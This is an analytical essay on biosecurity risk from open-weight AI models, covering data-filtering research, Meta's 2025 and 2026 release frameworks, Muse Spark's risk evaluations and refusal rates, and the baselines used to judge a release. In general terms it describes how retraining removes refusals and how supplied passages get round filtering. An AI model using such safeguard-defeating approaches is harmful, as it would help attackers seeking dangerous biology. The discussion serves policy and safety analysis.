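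The researchers then asked questions about harmless biology as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. When the filtered models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, they did no better than chance. They lost no measurable ability in unrelated subjects. They also substantially resisted relearning the knowledge when retrained for 10,000 steps on some 300 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps.

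This is the best evidence so far that a safeguard can survive open release. But O'Brien and colleagues conceded that 10,000 steps "is not a very large amount" for a determined attacker, and suggested that finding good material to retrain on may be the harder part. They also used far smaller models than the ones people worry about, and tested knowledge with multiple-choice questions rather than practical tasks.

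A more basic limit of filtering is that a model can still use information it is given. When the researchers gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, it answered well, and a model connected to a search engine could find such passages itself. Adding a second safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous topics, largely prevented the model from using supplied passages, but no combination of safeguards they tried withstood retraining and supplied passages together.

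In the 2025 version of the paper, O'Brien and colleagues argued that a model probably adds little in such cases, because a person could use the search tool directly. This is essentially Zuckerberg's search-engine argument, and both are weakened by the finding that novices with models did much better than novices with the internet alone. Filtering would still keep novices from getting a model that already knows the subject, but the model they had could explain whatever they found.

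Withholding biology that could help an attacker would also hurt legitimate users, because much of it is useful to people who develop vaccines and treatments. The developer of a closed model can give trusted scientists access to material that it withholds from others, but the developer of an open-weight model has to choose one version for everyone.

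## How Meta's release rules and its own test results changed

Meta first put its rules for releasing advanced models in writing in February 2025, in the Frontier AI Framework (Meta, 2025). The company started from the catastrophes it wanted to prevent rather than from a list of abilities a model must not have. For each catastrophe, it described threat scenarios, the paths a given kind of attacker could take to cause it. It then rated each model by how much the model would help someone follow one of those paths.

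Three of the catastrophes are chemical or biological. In the first, people with low or moderate skill get known weapons of medium impact. In the second, highly skilled people get high-impact weapons comparable to known ones, and in the third, they develop high-impact biological weapons with new capabilities. LeCun's argument about laboratory work applies mostly to less skilled attackers, so it has little bearing on the second and third.

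Meta put a catastrophe on its list only if it was "net new", meaning that nobody could already cause it at that scale, with that level of skill or at that cost, using existing tools and resources. This turned Zuckerberg's search-engine argument into a rule. But the criterion did not mention AI. If existing tools included other companies' models, any capable model a competitor published could remove a catastrophe from Meta's list.

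Meta would rate a model as critical risk if the model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario and Meta could not reduce the risk. Meta would then stop development until it found adequate safeguards. It would rate a model as high risk if the model gave "significant uplift" towards a scenario without making it possible, and would not release that model unless safeguards reduced the risk to moderate.

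The word "uniquely" made the critical rating very hard to reach. A model would not qualify, however dangerous it was, if an attacker could get the same help from another company's model. Nor would it qualify if it sped up every stage of an attack without being indispensable to any of them. Meta could still rate such a model high risk, but it set no numerical threshold for "significant". It explained in a footnote that the science of evaluation was not yet robust enough to provide one, and it left the final judgement to its senior managers. The rules also covered only models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones, so a model slightly behind them was not covered even if it could help an attacker.

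Meta argued that a model can have an ability without enabling harm, and that its approach would not hold back useful models that pose no catastrophic risk. That is a fair reason to look at outcomes, but it doesn't explain why Meta should stop developing a model only when that model is the sole source of help.

Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced, but Meta did not add a new test for deciding which models to hold back until nine months later.

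### The revision of April 2026

Meta replaced its old rules with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* on 7 April 2026. It now mainly assesses whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, which it defines as being "a material factor" in the outcome. Uniquely enabling a scenario is a much stricter test, which requires the model to be "an essential controlling factor", and meeting it is now only one of two ways a model can be rated critical.

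| Rating | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable a scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk. Stop development. | Further development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot reduce the risk. Develop only with safeguards. |
| High | The model gives significant uplift but does not enable a scenario. Do not release. | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario. Deploy only with safeguards. |
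| Moderate (2026: moderate or lower) | No significant uplift. Release. | The model could not substantially contribute to a scenario. Deploy. |

Meta made the tests stricter and the consequences milder, but both changes affected the critical rating more than the high one. For high-risk models, the old standard of "significant uplift" already tested how much a model helps, and the old rules already let Meta add safeguards until a model counted as moderate. A model can now be rated critical without being anyone's only source of help, but that rating no longer automatically halts development.

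The new rules also cover more models, and they no longer exempt a model for being slightly behind the leaders. They apply to any model that Meta trains with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They also apply to any model likely to be more capable in a dangerous field than Meta's existing models, or at least as advanced as one that Meta has already found could contribute to a catastrophe.

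Meta also changed its definition of "net new". A catastrophe now qualifies if nobody could bring it about with existing tools "but without access to general-purpose AI", so Meta can no longer drop one from its list because another company's model already makes it possible. Yet in the same document Meta defines an uplift study as a comparison with people who have textbooks, the internet "and existing AI models", so it may still measure a new model's contribution against what people can already do with other models.

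The rules also allow for LeCun's laboratory argument. When Meta judges a model, it may consider whether an attacker could get restricted materials or a laboratory.

Meta now has to assume a stronger attacker for open releases. When it tests the safeguards on a closed model, it considers people who try to trick the model through its normal interface. If it plans to publish the weights, it must also consider people who retrain the model, and it must do some retraining itself to find out how capable the model could become in a dangerous field. If Meta later opens a model that it first released closed, it must update its published assessment.

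This is a real improvement, but it creates a difficulty for Meta, because its example of an acceptable biological safeguard is a refusal rate, and retraining can remove refusals. In that example, the model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on BioTIER, SecureBio's set of 501 prompts about dangerous biology, and at least 40% of the time under typical attacks. Taken literally, the rules should stop Meta from publishing the weights of a high-risk model unless it has a safeguard that survives retraining, and even data filtering survives only partly.

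### What Meta found in Muse Spark

Later that month Meta published the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, which assesses the first model from its new superintelligence division. Meta rated Muse Spark high risk for chemical and biological misuse before safeguards. It said it could not rule out that the model would contribute substantially to an attack, so the rating is partly a precaution and doesn't prove that the model would help someone succeed.

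Muse Spark scored 49.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test, more than twice the virologists' average and level with the leading closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (49.5%) and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (46.9%). But the test measures knowledge that both virologists and attackers need.

Meta therefore worked with the consultancy Faculty on tasks that represent the obstacles most likely to stop an attacker. Fifteen tasks were chemical, 16 were biological, and 13 covered planning and carrying out an attack. Experts wrote a marking scheme for each task. Meta called a model's performance "possibly enabling" if its answers earned at least 50% of the points on average, and "likely enabling" if they earned at least 70%.

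Without its safeguards, Muse Spark reached at least the "possibly enabling" mark on 10 of the 15 chemical tasks, 8 of the 16 biological tasks and 12 of the 13 planning tasks. Meta reports the biological result as 50% in its chart but 53% in its text. A separate group of specialists reviewed some of the answers and agreed that the model could lower barriers for attackers.

These results could be too high or too low. The experts disagreed about which mistakes would ruin an attempt, so Meta's published scores don't account for such mistakes. An answer could therefore earn 70% of the points and still fail in the laboratory, as LeCun would expect. But the model worked without the internet or any other tools, and Meta expected it to do considerably better with them. The tests also had no human users, so they don't measure uplift directly.

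Even so, the rating is hard to reconcile with what Meta's leaders argued in 2024. If models only repeated what a quick search could find, Meta would have had no reason to think a model might be a material factor in a biological attack.

Meta ran the same tasks on three open-weight models, which it did not name. The strongest reached the mark on 8 chemical and 9 biological tasks, and on the same number of planning tasks as Muse Spark. The other two each reached it on 4 biological tasks and no chemical ones. So there was already a published model about as helpful on these tasks as the one Meta rated high risk. These results call for some caution because Meta used this same open-weight model to grade all the answers, including the model's own.

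Meta released Muse Spark only inside its assistant, Meta AI, and relied on refusals and monitoring as safeguards. Meta AI refused 98% of the BioTIER prompts, while Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, refused 21%. The monitoring was meant to deter people who kept trying and to spot worrying patterns in a user's requests over time. With both safeguards in place, Meta reduced its risk rating to moderate or lower.

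The comparison with other closed models partly supports Meta's view that closed weights do not guarantee safety. Meta AI refused 87% of the virology questions that SecureBio had labelled as ones a model should refuse, compared with 48% for Claude Opus 4.6, 9% for GPT-5.4 and 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, Meta tested the other companies' models through their developer interfaces, so the figures do not reflect any extra filters in those companies' consumer apps.

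Meta left malicious retraining out of its April assessment because users did not have the weights. It also postponed a full assessment of whether the model could help skilled people develop new kinds of biological weapon, which it thought less relevant to an assistant without a developer interface. Both decisions made sense for a closed product, but they mean the assessment could not justify publishing the weights. Meta promised new reports if it released the model in a substantially different way.

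### Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open

Meta returned to open releases on 10 August 2026. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot of its struggling AI* (2026) reported that Meta had published an open model called Muse Glimmer and promised the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within a few weeks. In defending Glimmer's release, Meta argued partly that larger open models score higher than Glimmer does.

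Meta released the promised weights on 15 October, about nine weeks after the announcement, under the name Muse Spark Open. The model has 816 billion parameters, about twice as many as the largest Llama 3.1, but uses only 42 billion of them at a time. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), it runs on two high-end Apple desktop computers.

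Meta acknowledged that open weights need special consideration, so it gave the model additional safety training. It reported strong safeguards in every risk category it measured. It also said the model met the release thresholds of another set of rules, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. In the announcement, Meta referred readers to a model card for detailed results and promised a full evaluation report "soon".

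Meta's announcement does not explain how a model related to one it had rated high risk before safeguards became safe enough to publish. Meta may have made the open version less capable in biology. It may have found that the new safety training withstands retraining, which would be an important result for the field. Or it may have compared the model with other open models and concluded that it added little risk. Each explanation would need different evidence. Of the safeguards Meta described in April, only the refusals can carry over to a downloaded model, and Meta invites developers in the announcement to train the model further.

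Meta has not gone back to opening all its models, although Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, presented the release as a change of direction. Three days earlier, in *Muse Wonder* (2026), Meta had launched its most capable models, which customers reach through a paid interface. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reported that Meta wants to keep Wonder proprietary and that Alexandr Wang cited security and performance. "Security" could equally mean preventing biological misuse or preventing hacking.

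The people who decide on releases also run Meta's AI work. Under the April framework, either the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk, who reports to him, approves each model. The board of directors has only general oversight of products and compliance. In August, Huxiu's *扎克伯格发长文定义Meta的AI路线图* (2026), a Chinese report on Zuckerberg's essay, said he had proposed an AI safety governance system with a role for an independent board. Meta's October announcement does not mention the board or indicate that anyone outside management had to agree before the weights were released.

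### Three baselines

Since 2024 Meta has compared its models with three different baselines, and the choice of baseline largely determines how dangerous a release looks. In his 2024 letter, Zuckerberg compared them with a search engine. In its April 2026 framework, Meta uses a world without general-purpose AI as the baseline for deciding which catastrophes count. In its case for Glimmer, Meta compared the model with other open models that people can already download.

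Comparing a model with a search engine gives similar results to comparing it with a world without AI, because neither baseline improves when a company publishes a new model. The world without AI is the more demanding comparison, since it still contains textbooks, teachers and specialised software. The virologists took their test without language models, so their average score of 22.1% roughly measures what skilled people can do without AI. Muse Spark scored 27.6 percentage points higher.

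Open models that anyone can download keep improving, which raises the baseline for judging Muse Spark. In Meta's report, Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta published in April 2025, scored 26.1% on virology, and Kimi K2.5 scored 41.6%. Muse Spark far outperforms human experts, but its virology score is only 8.1 points above Kimi K2.5's. On the biological obstacle tasks, the best open model reached the mark on one more task than Muse Spark did.

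Suppose Meta had published Muse Spark with that score, and each developer compared its model only with the best one already available. Llama 4 Maverick scored 4.0 points above the virologists' average, Kimi K2.5 added another 15.5, and Muse Spark would have added 8.1. The total is 27.6 points, the full gap between the virologists and Muse Spark. With enough releases in between, every step could be arbitrarily small and the total would be the same. A model that scores below the current best, as Glimmer does, adds nothing by this measure.

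Meta can cite Moonshot's model to justify its next release, and Moonshot can then cite Meta's release to justify its own, without anyone having to ask whether the total risk has become too high. This problem exists even though quiz scores don't measure danger directly and the risk may rise in jumps or level off as scores increase.

Defenders of openness can accept all this and still find the comparison reasonable, because a company controls only its own releases. If attackers can already download Kimi K2.5, keeping a similar American model closed does not hinder them, but it leaves researchers and small companies to use a Chinese model or pay for a closed one. People normally judge a decision by the difference it makes, and by that standard a release that helps other people without helping attackers is a good one. If the total risk is too high, the remedy is better defences, which Meta would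 not provide by withholding a model.

This argument is strong for a developer whose model is behind the best open models. Meta calls Muse Spark Open the most capable *American* open-weight model, so Chinese models may be as good or better. But the argument doesn't work for a developer that publishes the best open model in the world, because that release sets a new baseline for everyone else.

Benchmark scores can also miss part of what a release adds. Two models with the same score may succeed at different tasks, so an attacker with both could do more than with either alone. People who could not run a larger model may be able to run one that needs only two desktop computers. If a rival would publish something similar in six months, releasing now still gives attackers access six months earlier and leaves less time to prepare defences.

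So a developer needs to compare a new model with other open models to see what one more release would change. It also needs to compare the model with a world without AI, to see how much danger all the releases have created together and whether it is time for governments to act or for developers to agree on a limit.

### How Thinking Machines decides

Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, published its own policy for open releases on 31 July 2026, after releasing two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) covers both whether the model is safe and whether the "ecosystem" it will enter is ready. To prepare that ecosystem, the company plans to release models in stages, support defenders and work with safety researchers. At each point it will choose the most open option that the evidence supports. It is also studying whether developers can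 separate dangerous abilities from general intelligence.

Considering whether the world is ready for a model makes total risk part of the decision again. A competitor's release may make one more model seem harmless, but it does not improve vaccines or the screening of suspicious orders, and if anything it gives defenders more to do. The policy's weakness is that readiness is hard to measure, and a company that wants to publish a model has an interest in finding that the world is ready.

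Meta's rules also allow a model to be released in stages, first to Meta's own staff, then to small groups of vetted outsiders, then as a closed product and finally as open weights. But the April framework does not require a model to go through these stages in order or set a waiting period between them. Muse Spark went through something similar in practice. About six months passed between the closed product and the open weights, which gave Meta a chance to see how people tried to misuse the model before giving up control of it.
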